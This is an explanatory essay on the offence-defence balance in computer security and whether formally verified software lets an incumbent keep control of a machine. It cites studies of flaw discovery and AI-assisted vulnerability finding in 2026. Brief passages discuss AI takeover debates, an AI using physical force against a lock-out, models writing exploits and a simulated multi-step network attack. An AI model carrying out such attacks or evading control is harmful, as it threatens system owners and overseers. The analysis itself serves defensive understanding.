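# Defender's Advantage in Computer Security: Whether the Last Party to Install Verified Software Keeps Control of a Machine

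## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

A defender has the advantage in computer security when keeping a machine is easier than taking it from somebody else. Most people in the field give the advantage to the attacker, who needs only one mistake, while the defender must remove them all. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the common description of security as "fundamentally favoring attackers over defenders". The argument for the opposite conclusion is roughly that software can be free of mistakes an attacker could use, and can control what anyone installs on the machine next. A party who installs such software would therefore keep the machine, however clever its rivals are.

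One example is a home router that shipped with a flaw in its settings page. If a stranger sends the page a request built in a certain way, the router runs part of the request as a command. The flaw is public knowledge. Two parties want the router and can reach it over the internet. One is the internet provider that leases it to the household, and the other is a criminal who collects such machines and rents them to spammers.

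Suppose first that neither party repairs anything. On Monday the criminal sends the request and installs a program on the router. On Tuesday the provider gets in with the same request, deletes the program and installs its own. The settings page still has its mistake, so the criminal gets back in on Wednesday. Whoever sent the request last controls the router, and control keeps shifting between them as long as both keep sending it.

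Now suppose that on Tuesday the provider replaces all the router's software with a version that has no mistakes a stranger could exploit and accepts further changes only if they carry the provider's digital signature. On Wednesday the criminal's request arrives and fails. The criminal can try the router's other services or send a forged update, but if the new software really has no exploitable mistakes, these attempts also fail and the provider keeps control of the router.

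If the criminal is the careful party instead, the criminal keeps the router, and the provider's request fails for the same reason. Neither party will lose the router through the settings page, but either might lose it in some other way. For example, a person in the house could throw it out, or a thief could copy the signing key.

### The terms

Security specialists call the mistake in the settings page a *vulnerability*. A *flaw*, the shorter word used here, is a mistake in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. The criminal's request is an *exploit*, an input or program that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A flaw can exist in a product for years without anyone writing an exploit for it.

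A *patch* is a change to software that removes a flaw. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers learn of before a fix exists, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The router can be open to attack even without a zero-day, because the maker may have issued a patch months ago that nobody has installed. Schneier describes this delay between the release of a patch and its installation in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. The delay is longer at large organisations, which test updates before installing them because an update might break systems they depend on.

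A single compromised router is of little use to a criminal, but many compromised machines under one party's command form a *botnet*. One way to build a botnet is with a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A worm that enters through a router's settings page can compromise as many routers in an afternoon as a person working through a list of addresses could in several years.

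*Control of a machine* means the power to decide which software runs on it and which changes it accepts. Someone who can read the household's traffic but cannot change the router's software has access without control. The *incumbent* is the party that currently has control, whether or not it is the rightful owner. A *lock-out* occurs when the incumbent closes the routes by which another party could install software.

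The argument also relies on *formal verification*, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. A computer then checks the proof. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows for, while testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument is short.

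1. It is possible to reduce the flaws that an attacker can reach to none.
2. Software already on a machine can determine what software anyone installs on it next.
3. Some party gets to install software with both of these properties before its rivals do, or over the top of theirs.
4. Where an attacker can reach no flaw, greater skill gains the attacker nothing.

The last party to install verified software therefore keeps control of the machine against any rival, however skilled, who can get in only through the software.

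The word "reach" in the first premise means that the argument does not need perfect software. For example, a router's settings page might garble any network name with an accent in it, but no stranger can use that mistake to install anything. If the page has a dangerous mistake, the provider can either repair it or stop the router from showing the page to the internet, which leaves the flaw in the code but puts it out of every distant attacker's reach. A small program with few connections to the outside is therefore much more likely to satisfy the premise than a large one with many.

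Phones commonly satisfy a mild form of Premise 2 by rejecting system updates that lack the maker's signature. The argument needs a stronger form, in which the check covers every route by which software could arrive. Premise 1 does not imply this, because a computer can work exactly as specified and still run any program a visitor loads, if its specification allows that. The incumbent's machine needs both properties, because a rival can bypass even a strict signature check through a flaw in the program that does the checking.

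The third premise is a claim about events, so no proof about software could establish it. Flawless software is no use to its author if a rival's flawless software reaches the router first. The phrase "or over the top of theirs" covers the usual case, in which someone else's software is already on the machine. The provider in the example arrived second but still took control, because the criminal had left the router vulnerable.

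The last premise requires that there be no flaws, rather than few, because removing most of them barely hinders a very capable attacker. Suppose that a machine has *n* reachable flaws, any one of which is enough to give control, and that an attacker finds each independently with probability *q*. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If a middling attacker has *q* = 0.05, reducing the flaws from twenty to one lowers this chance from about 64 percent to 5 percent. The same reduction lowers the chance only from near certainty to 99 percent for a brilliant attacker with *q* = 0.99. If *n* is zero, the chance is zero for both attackers.

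The numbers are only an illustration, because real flaws are not independent and an attacker often has to chain several together. Security against weak attackers improves gradually as the defender removes flaws, but against very strong attackers nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the last one. A defender who wrongly believes the last flaw is gone has therefore gained very little against strong attackers.

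### Incumbents and rightful owners

None of the four premises concerns who should have the machine. If the criminal installs the flawless software, the criminal is the "defender" in this argument, and the provider that owns the router and leases it out is an attacker. Formal verification does not help the provider, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the criminal can write a specification under which only the criminal may change the software.

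Rightful owners have other advantages. A router's maker installs software at the factory, before any criminal can reach the device, so the legitimate side always goes first and loses that advantage only by shipping flawed software. The household can physically unplug the router, and owners can go to court. These are reasons to expect that the incumbent will often be legitimate, but they are not part of the argument, which would favour a thief who was the incumbent just as strongly.

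### Why the first installer is also the last

The conclusion can be stated in terms of either the first party to install or the last. Both descriptions refer to the same party, although they sound contradictory.

The maker controls the router first, at the factory, followed by the criminal on Monday and the provider on Tuesday. Each party after the maker got in because the software already on the router allowed it, by design or through a flaw. At some point a party may install software that lets no other party in. That party is then the last of all the parties to control the router. It is also the first to install software that locks everyone else out, because if an earlier party had done so, no later party could have taken control.

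"Last" refers to the party, so the provider can keep updating its own software under its own signature for years without adding a step to the sequence. If a rival gets in later, the supposed lock-out was flawed, and the sequence continues until some party builds a better one.

Until somebody can produce a real lock-out, it is better to install late, because each newcomer displaces the one before. After that, installing early is better. A party with ordinary, flawed software gains only a few days on the router by rushing, but if two parties both have flawless software, only the first to install it can keep control.

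### Where the argument comes from

The four premises combine points that several people made separately, most of them while arguing about artificial intelligence. The best-known occasion was a debate on 15 August 2023 between George Hotz, a programmer who first became famous for hacking consumer devices, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects that machines far more intelligent than people would wipe out humanity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated the debate, which ran for about ninety minutes on YouTube. Hotz and Yudkowsky mainly discussed how fast AI would advance and whether AI systems would cooperate against humans, with secure software as a side issue.

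*Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Hotz, 2023) records a disagreement over whether AIs would write programs in Coq or Lean, languages in which a programmer can state a property of a program and have the computer check a proof of it. Hotz doubts they would. Hotz argues that people avoid these languages because searching for a program is harder in them, and that this difficulty has nothing to do with human limitations. AI systems would therefore face it too, and would still write bugs even after they became better programmers than Hotz. Hotz also argues that slower coders lose in a competitive environment, and writes, "If you are writing 0 bugs, you are coding too slowly."

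This is a serious point, though it counts more against the third premise than the first. Hotz worries that whoever stops to perfect their software will arrive late, but does not say that flawless software is impossible. Arriving late may well ruin a company that sells new features every month, but it need not prevent the careful party from controlling a router, because the hasty rival's software has flaws that the careful party can use to install over it. The careful party loses the machine by being slow only if the rival's lock-out happens to be good enough to keep it out.

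Hotz also makes a remark in the post that partly resembles the fourth premise. He expects that a superintelligent AI could not crack the keys of AES, a standard cipher, and infers that many other searches will stay hard for it too. But an AES key exists and is hard to find because there are so many candidates, so a better search method could in principle find it, whereas no search method can find a reachable flaw in a machine that has none.

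In the discussion of the debate on LessWrong, one participant combined the premises about flaws and about skill, arguing that software proven secure against every class of error would withstand any technical attack, however intelligent the attacker. The participant granted that the work is enormous and suggested giving it to AI systems. They would translate existing software, module by module, into formal definitions for people to inspect, and then another captive AI, with access to the source code and compiler, would try to break the result. Others replied that hardware never behaves exactly like the abstraction programmers reason about, that writing the specifications is extremely hard, and that an AI shut out of the software could use physical force.

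A year earlier, the computer scientist Darmani had raised the question on the same forum in *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* (2022). Darmani argued that "unhackable systems are very possible" because flaws are not a natural feature of software: "someone has to put them there." Darmani's examples were a verified hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems side by side on one machine), a sandbox called RockSalt and the operating-system kernel seL4. Darmani then asked readers to assume that software was secure, even on old devices, and to say how much safer the world would be from AI. The assumption did not cover attacks on hardware, such as Rowhammer, which changes the contents of memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

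Davidad makes the same claim in *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware security, citing HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. According to Davidad, the project showed that people can build software systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain". The phrase "in the software domain" makes the same exemption as Darmani's claim. Both claims support the first premise for some systems, but they don't show that anyone could do the same for all the software people use.

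Several people who replied to Darmani doubted this. A participant writing as jbash, who reported about twenty-five years of full-time work in security, called "unhackable" an oversell because somebody would have to specify correct behaviour for a huge, constantly changing system and for each of its parts. jbash also argued that firms will not ship safe code unless it costs less to deliver than unsafe code, quarter by quarter. Another participant, JBlack, estimated that software failures cost perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, while building everything to a verifiable standard would cost trillions, because the work takes five to ten times as long and the world has about 30 million developers. That estimate is based on human labour. A third participant expected AI tools that generate code to prove things about the code as well, which would make the cost much lower.

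On timing, jbash was even more pessimistic, arguing that an attacker who can choose from the whole internet will target whatever nobody has hardened, so the defenders would have to finish everywhere before the very smart attacker appears. Schneier leaves the same race open for ordinary patches. The defender gains the advantage if AI can write and test patches fast enough, and otherwise attackers keep their window. But jbash's requirement goes beyond what the four premises cover. They concern a single machine, so the provider that has locked its router keeps control of it even if the criminal controls every other router in the street.

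## Why attackers usually have the advantage, and when defenders do

The *offence-defence balance* compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. The term comes from the study of war, where defenders have usually had the advantage. An old rule of thumb is that an invading army needs three soldiers for every defending soldier. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that people commonly believe attackers have the advantage in computer security, although scholars have debated this for decades without agreeing.

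### Three meanings of "advantage"

Someone who says attackers have the advantage may mean that attacks are cheap, that an attack on a chosen target will probably work, or that attackers end up better off for having attacked. Suppose the criminal from the router example sends the same request to a million routers and gets into a thousand of them. Each attempt costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so the attacks are cheap. But the criminal's chance of taking over a particular router may be zero if its owner has repaired it. Whether the criminal makes money depends on what spammers will pay for a thousand routers.

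Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares attacking with defending by the benefit of each minus its cost. Slayton argues that the result depends on who is attacking whom, and for what, so no single answer holds for all of computing. The main example is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage machinery at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. The worm got in, but the attackers probably spent far more than Iran did, mostly on learning how the machinery worked, which engineers pass on to one another and seldom write down. By Slayton's account, they delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. Both sides thought the programme mattered far more than the money, so spending more than Iran would not have deterred the attackers.

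The argument that the last party to install verified software keeps control of the machine concerns whether an attack on one target succeeds, so attacks that take few resources do not weaken it. The usual argument for the attacker's advantage is that the defender will nearly always have missed a flaw.

### Anderson's two testers

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used simple arithmetic to argue that attackers have the advantage. Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs an average of 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the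 help of allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs. Paddy, the attacker, finds about one a year. Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1 percent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, both ten times too high by his own assumptions, which overstates Brian's chances.) After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and Brian has roughly a 10 percent chance of knowing each one. The chance that Brian knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. Anderson concluded that Paddy "has thermodynamics on his side" and that even a modest attacker can break anything large and complex.

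Brian, the defender, puts ten thousand times as much effort into finding bugs as Paddy, the attacker, but still loses. Paddy can use any bug that Brian has missed, and Brian has missed nearly all of them.

### Searching until the flaws run out

Brian struggles because he has searched for only a hundredth of the time it takes to find an average bug. If he searched long enough, the result would change completely.

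In a simple model, all *n* bugs are usable flaws, each takes *M* hours to find on average, and the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has gone unnoticed. A particular flaw then survives *T* hours of searching with probability exp(−*T*/*M*), where exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. A defender who searches for *T* hours and repairs everything found leaves *n* × exp(−*T*/*M*) flaws on average. An attacker who then searches for *A* hours finds each of those with probability 1 − exp(−*A*/*M*).

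With Anderson's figures of a million flaws and a billion hours, the formula gives these results against a weak attacker with Paddy's 1,000 hours and a very strong attacker with 10 billion.

| Hours the defender searches | Flaws left | Flaws the weak attacker expects to find | Flaws the strong attacker expects to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | about 990,000 | about 1 | about 990,000 |
| 10 billion | about 45 | about 0.00005 | about 45 |
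| 20 billion | about 0.002 | about 0.000000002 | about 0.002 |

After 10 billion hours of work, the defender has removed all but 45 of the million flaws. Paddy could search for a lifetime without finding one, but the strong attacker still finds nearly all 45. Another 10 billion hours of defence leaves an average of 0.002 flaws, or about one chance in 500 that any remain. The strong attacker will then almost certainly find nothing, even with a hundred times the hours.

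Twenty billion hours would take Brian 2,000 years. The world's roughly 30 million software developers, at 2,000 hours a year each, could do it in about four months if they all worked only on one product. People will never do this by hand, so the calculation matters only if machines can do the searching.

Progress also slows as fewer flaws remain. The defender finds half the flaws in the first 0.7 billion hours, but the last flaw alone takes a billion hours on average. The defender can't easily tell when the work is finished, because even if one flaw remains, there is a 90 percent chance that the next 100 million hours will turn up nothing.

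Anderson considered three ways out of the trap, and the formula shows that they differ greatly in value.

- Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about a hundred volunteers to find one a year, which Anderson thought he could manage. Brian would still need about 15 billion hours, instead of 20 billion, to get down to 0.002 flaws.
- A single change might remove a whole class of flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that translates source code into instructions for the machine) prevents one common kind of memory error. If that removed half of all the flaws, and they were no harder to find than the rest, it would save Brian only 0.7 billion hours.
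- The part of the system that security depends on might be made very small. This helps far more, because a small program has fewer flaws and Brian can also search each line of it more thoroughly. Take a program one ten-thousandth the size of Windows 2000, with 100 flaws. If Brian spends all his time on it, each flaw should take about 100,000 hours to find instead of a billion. He gets down to 0.002 flaws in about 1.1 million hours, or six weeks.

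Anderson did not expect the small program to arrive soon, because it would make work harder for application developers, whom operating system vendors need to please. This market objection is weaker for routers than for desktop computers.

Some of the formula's assumptions are weak, including that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the million flaws take a hundred times as long to find as the rest. After 20 billion hours the defender has removed practically all of the ordinary flaws, but about 8,200 of the 10,000 hard ones remain, and a strong attacker would find many of them.

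The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers add just ten a year while Brian spends his 10 million hours searching, the number of flaws settles at about 1,000, where he finds them as fast as programmers add them. A defender who wants to reach zero flaws must therefore stop changing the software, or check each change much more closely than the original.

Imperfect patches matter much less than patches the machine's owner never installs. If one repair in ten introduces another flaw, 0.015 flaws remain after 20 billion hours instead of 0.002.

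### Why more effort helps attackers first

Attackers and defenders can both use better tools for finding flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides search harder, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

This model is simpler than the exponential one. A system has *N* flaws, and no new ones appear. The two sides search independently, and each finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender has not found.

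Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender spend the same amount looking for them. If each finds two, the attacker will know, on average, 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. This number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, which helps the attacker. As both approach a complete list, their lists become nearly the same.

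The amount an attacker must spend to succeed changes in the same way. To expect to find one flaw that the defender has missed, the attacker must find about 1.1 flaws if the defender has found one of the ten, two if the defender has found five, and all ten if the defender has found nine. Once the defender has found more than nine on average, no amount of spending is enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the most important fact about the balance is that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed for success depends on how much the defender has already spent. They object that people often hide this by giving a fixed ratio, as if an attack that costs three times as much as the defence would always succeed.

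They name four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, though it could also arise without them. In terms of software, they are roughly these:

1. If the defender has found a flaw, it is of no use to the attacker.
2. With enough effort, the defender can find every flaw.
3. At some lower level of effort, the attacker is likely to find something that the defender has missed.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it gets through at any one of them.

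Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a case where the pattern probably fails. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and one in five interceptors misses. Two of ten missiles get through, or twenty of a hundred, so doubling both sides' spending doubles the damage. The ship could fire more interceptors at each missile, but with enough of them in the air, they would get in each other's way. The same problem arises in software when a fix works only some of the time or reaches only some of the machines.

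Even where all four conditions hold, the balance may shift towards defenders long before any particular defender is safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure an attacker's success by the number of flaws, but an attacker often needs only one. In the example with a million flaws, if both sides search equally long, the number that the attacker has found and the defender has missed peaks at 250,000, when each side has spent about 0.7 billion hours. The number then falls, but the attacker can still expect to have at least one such flaw until each side has spent about 13.8 billion hours, twenty times as long.

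Automation may shorten the dangerous period. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can repair whatever the attacker would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. For this reason, they judged the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but thought it would decisively favour defenders if tools ever found the great majority of flaws faster than programmers added new ones.

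### Advantages other than finding flaws first

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments for each side from the literature and asked how AI would affect them. Some of these arguments matter much more than others in determining who keeps control of a single machine.

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a defender who finds and blocks a million ways in, and an inferior attacker who can find only a thousand. The attacker gets in if the defender has missed any of the thousand. If the defender's million were 99.9 percent of all the ways in, and the attacker's thousand were a random draw from all of them, the attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of getting in. Lohn adds that the draw may not be random. If the defender finds everything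 the inferior attacker finds, that attacker can't get in, and only an attacker of equal ability is dangerous.

Attackers also choose whom to attack, as jbash pointed out in reply to Darmani. A criminal who wants a ransom can look for the hospital or school with the worst defences, and these easier targets may draw attackers away from a well-defended machine.

Even well-defended machines have to keep running reliably, and a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many sectors. Attackers can tolerate failure much better, since they can usually try again when an exploit breaks, although the failure may reveal what they were attempting.

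The strongest argument for the defenders is that they decide what an attacker has to face. They can choose which programs a computer has, which connections it accepts and whether it is on the internet at all. Lohn thinks that the best human attackers will usually get into any target given enough time, and that expert AI attackers would therefore often beat expert AI defenders. But this depends on many flaws remaining undiscovered. If defenders find most of them, or build more systems that are provably secure, even superhuman attackers would have fewer ways in.

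Defenders can also watch their own machines and use as much computing power on them as they can afford. A defender can take as long as needed to scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, while an intruder who scans it on the defender's machine, or copies it elsewhere, risks being noticed. This advantage disappears if the software is public, because the attacker can then study it on their own machine. Defenders also do not always use the advantage. Lohn quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

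Another argument for defenders is that attackers must get through every layer of defence. This is compatible with the claim that attackers need only one success, because they can try repeatedly. Suppose a network has five layers and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of passing each. One attempt succeeds about 33 percent of the time, but ten independent attempts give the attacker a 98 percent chance of at least one success. If the defender notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 33 percent, so layers help most when the defender detects failed attempts.

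Only two of Lohn's nine arguments for defenders clearly favour a lawful owner over a criminal who already controls the machine: attacks are usually illegal, and they can provoke retaliation.

Lohn does not conclude which side the arguments favor overall, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. According to CSET's summary of the work, AI could help defenders more than attackers if defenders keep up with new discoveries and use their power to slow intruders down, but that outcome is "far from guaranteed".

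### Organisations that patch late

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition is that a flaw becomes useless to attackers once the defender has found it. But the company that finds and repairs a flaw often doesn't run the affected machine. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many organisations will therefore never reach the range in which more effort favours the defence. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

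One example is WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and demanded payment. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so it spread among machines whose owners had not installed the patch. In the same year, Chinese state hackers took the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. The company had learned in March about the flaw the hackers used and patched most of its systems within days, but it overlooked one old web application. The hackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An audit had warned the company years earlier that it did not have an accurate list of its equipment.

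For these organisations, a patch can at first increase the risk of attack, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. One of the paper's authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model from 2024, to write working exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using the public descriptions and the record of changes to the code. Much stronger models are now available.

Murphy and Stone think that neglecting security used to be a fairly reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, there were far more vulnerable companies than they had time to attack, and most escaped notice. With AI, each attack takes less effort, so attackers can go after companies that were not worth the trouble before. A company that reacts only after an attack may need years to catch up, and will be competing for security staff with everyone else who has just been attacked.

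They also consider how AI could help defenders. It could maintain the equipment inventory that Equifax lacked, and help software makers ship fewer flaws, which would benefit even careless customers. Murphy and Stone expect these gains to come slowly, because each company's systems are different and most of the code in use was written long ago. Lohn is more hopeful about small organisations. If expert AI becomes widely available, they could defend themselves as well as the largest companies do now, and might even be harder to attack because they have less to defend.

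The attacker's advantage depends heavily on who decides when to install a patch. Murphy and Stone's evidence comes mainly from businesses where someone on the staff has to install it. The owner's inertia matters much less where the maker can install updates without asking, as the provider does on its leased routers. Murphy and Stone's argument therefore doesn't refute the claim about a single machine with no reachable flaws, but it suggests that many machines will still have such flaws when a capable attacker arrives.

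### Assessments in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) left open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It noted that both can use the same ability to find flaws, and that the outcome depends partly on who gets access to the models, what research is funded and what standards apply. For example, attackers can use any AI tool that works, but defenders in critical industries have no standard way to check whether one is reliable enough.

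The report also said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, but this soon went out of date. In a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was actively defending the network.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) forecasts that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later. AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find a flaw and write an exploit. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems without breaking them. In the longer run, AI could let defenders continuously search for flaws, patch them and verify software, using a full view of their own systems that attackers would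 find hard to match.

The best evidence on results so far comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large, mostly American firms early access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares flaws in these firms' products with those in the products of Chinese and Russian firms, which could not use the model. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent.

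These percentages overstate the benefit to defenders. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and tripling the number of disclosures would by itself cut the exploited share by two thirds. The results therefore give no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, but they do not show that attackers found fewer flaws to use. Mosk considers the pattern consistent with defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found, as Anderson's arithmetic would predict while most flaws are still undiscovered.

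Project Glasswing was also an unusually favourable case for defenders, because they had a much better tool than outside researchers could get. It therefore does not test the National Academies' forecast, which is about a world where attackers have strong tools too. Mosk could see when a maker released a fix but not when users installed it, and users who installed it late may have gained very little.

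## Whether a program's flaws can be found and fixed until none remain

The argument's first premise is that a defender can remove every flaw an attacker can reach. A few small programs come with a mathematical proof of correctness, but most software does not. For the rest, developers test the program, read its code, fix the flaws they find and publish a new version. If they kept doing this without adding new flaws, they would eventually have none left to fix. In 2026 AI models began finding hundreds of flaws, and some developers now think they can reach that point.

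### Sparse or dense flaws

In 2014 American officials and security researchers were debating whether the National Security Agency should use the software flaws it found for spying or report them to the software's makers. Schneier, in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argued that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If there are few, each repair removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, but if there are many, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different flaws, so repairing the ones the Americans find barely hinders the Chinese.

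Geer (2014), a security specialist, argued in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* that removing one flaw clearly improves a program that has six, but has no detectable value in one that has six thousand. He wanted the US government to buy newly found flaws at ten times any rival offer and publish them all. The plan would work only if flaws were fairly scarce, which Geer believed they were. But he had heard of web applications so large that only machines could have written them, and said that machine-written flaws might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

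Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. A defender who removes the easy-to-find flaws may therefore stop ordinary criminals, but not an attacker who can find the harder ones.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) gave a third answer. Flaws are sparse in a single heavily studied program, such as the Chrome browser, and repairing them makes the program safer. But the world contains an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. This is a bigger problem for the owner of a laptop, who depends on far more code, than for the internet provider in the earlier example, which can choose a handful of programs for its router.

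Whether flaws count as dense also depends on how fast people can find them. Six thousand flaws are far too many for a team that finds six a year, but a team that finds three hundred a month could find most of them in a few years.

Nobody can count the flaws that remain, and rules of thumb about flaws per line of code are too rough to help. Geer (2019) cites 0.1 flaws per thousand lines, from the testing company Veracode. In the operating system OpenBSD, researchers counted fewer than 0.007 reported flaws per thousand lines. The gap could mean that OpenBSD is better written, or that people had found only a small part of its flaws. Researchers can learn more by measuring whether discoveries slow down over time and how often separate searchers find the same flaw.

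### Whether discoveries slow down

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla examined whether the rate at which people found flaws in four operating systems had declined over time. He found no convincing decline in three of them, and other factors might have explained the decline in the fourth. If years of repairs hadn't made flaws any rarer, finding them might not be worth the effort.

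In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They used public records of every change to the code to work out when each flaw had entered it. They took the May 1998 version as a baseline and followed the next seven and a half years. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 were already in the baseline version. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second half (one falls outside the two counts), a statistically significant decline.

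Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 42 undiscovered.

They also found that exponential models, like the one used in the earlier calculation with a million flaws, did not fit the data. Of their seven models, only a logarithmic one fitted, in which progress keeps slowing down. The rate of reports roughly halved during the study, but in a logarithmic model the next halving takes twice as long. One would expect this if some flaws are much harder to find than others.

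The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports also fall when searchers lose interest, so a decline does not prove that the flaws are running out.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the browser Firefox. Both became more secure with age, but the developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Repairs improve old code, but developers also introduce new flaws when they add code.

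### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Suppose two parties search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find. If the second party has found a tenth of all the flaws, it should also have found about a tenth of the first party's. The share of the first party's flaws that the second has also found is therefore an estimate of the share of all flaws that the second has found. If one list has 100 flaws, the other has 50 and they share five, the best estimate of the total is 100 × 50 / 5, or 1,000.

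In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how often different people find the same flaws, using a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws the group was keeping secret. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40 percent. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found the flaw, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

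Some people in the trade disputed the long lifetimes. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gave some support to a shorter figure.

It is more common for more than one party to find the same flaw among publicly reported flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that this happened with 12.7 percent of the flaws in its data. The share ranged from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

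On the simple assumptions above, 5.7 percent would mean that outsiders found about one flaw in eighteen each year. But both assumptions are wrong. Flaws that have already been found are probably easier to find than average, so the overlap overstates the share of all flaws that outsiders find. It may also understate that share, because Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit hunters look for different flaws with different methods. They concluded that a small overlap could mean that flaws are dense, that they are very hard to find, or both. In any of these cases, public searches before 2016 did not come close to finding every flaw.

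### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, started scanning the browser with Anthropic's AI models in February 2026. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and a scan with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla wrote that a single flaw of this kind would have been a "red-alert" in 2025.

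Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Of the April flaws not among the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla itself found 111, about a third of those with older methods.

Some of the flaws had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. One was in the browser's table layout code, where a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the space set aside for a number. It went undetected through years of *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks it.

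Not all of the 271 flaws would let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that normal activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them, but it does not usually check whether anyone could build a working exploit. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape.

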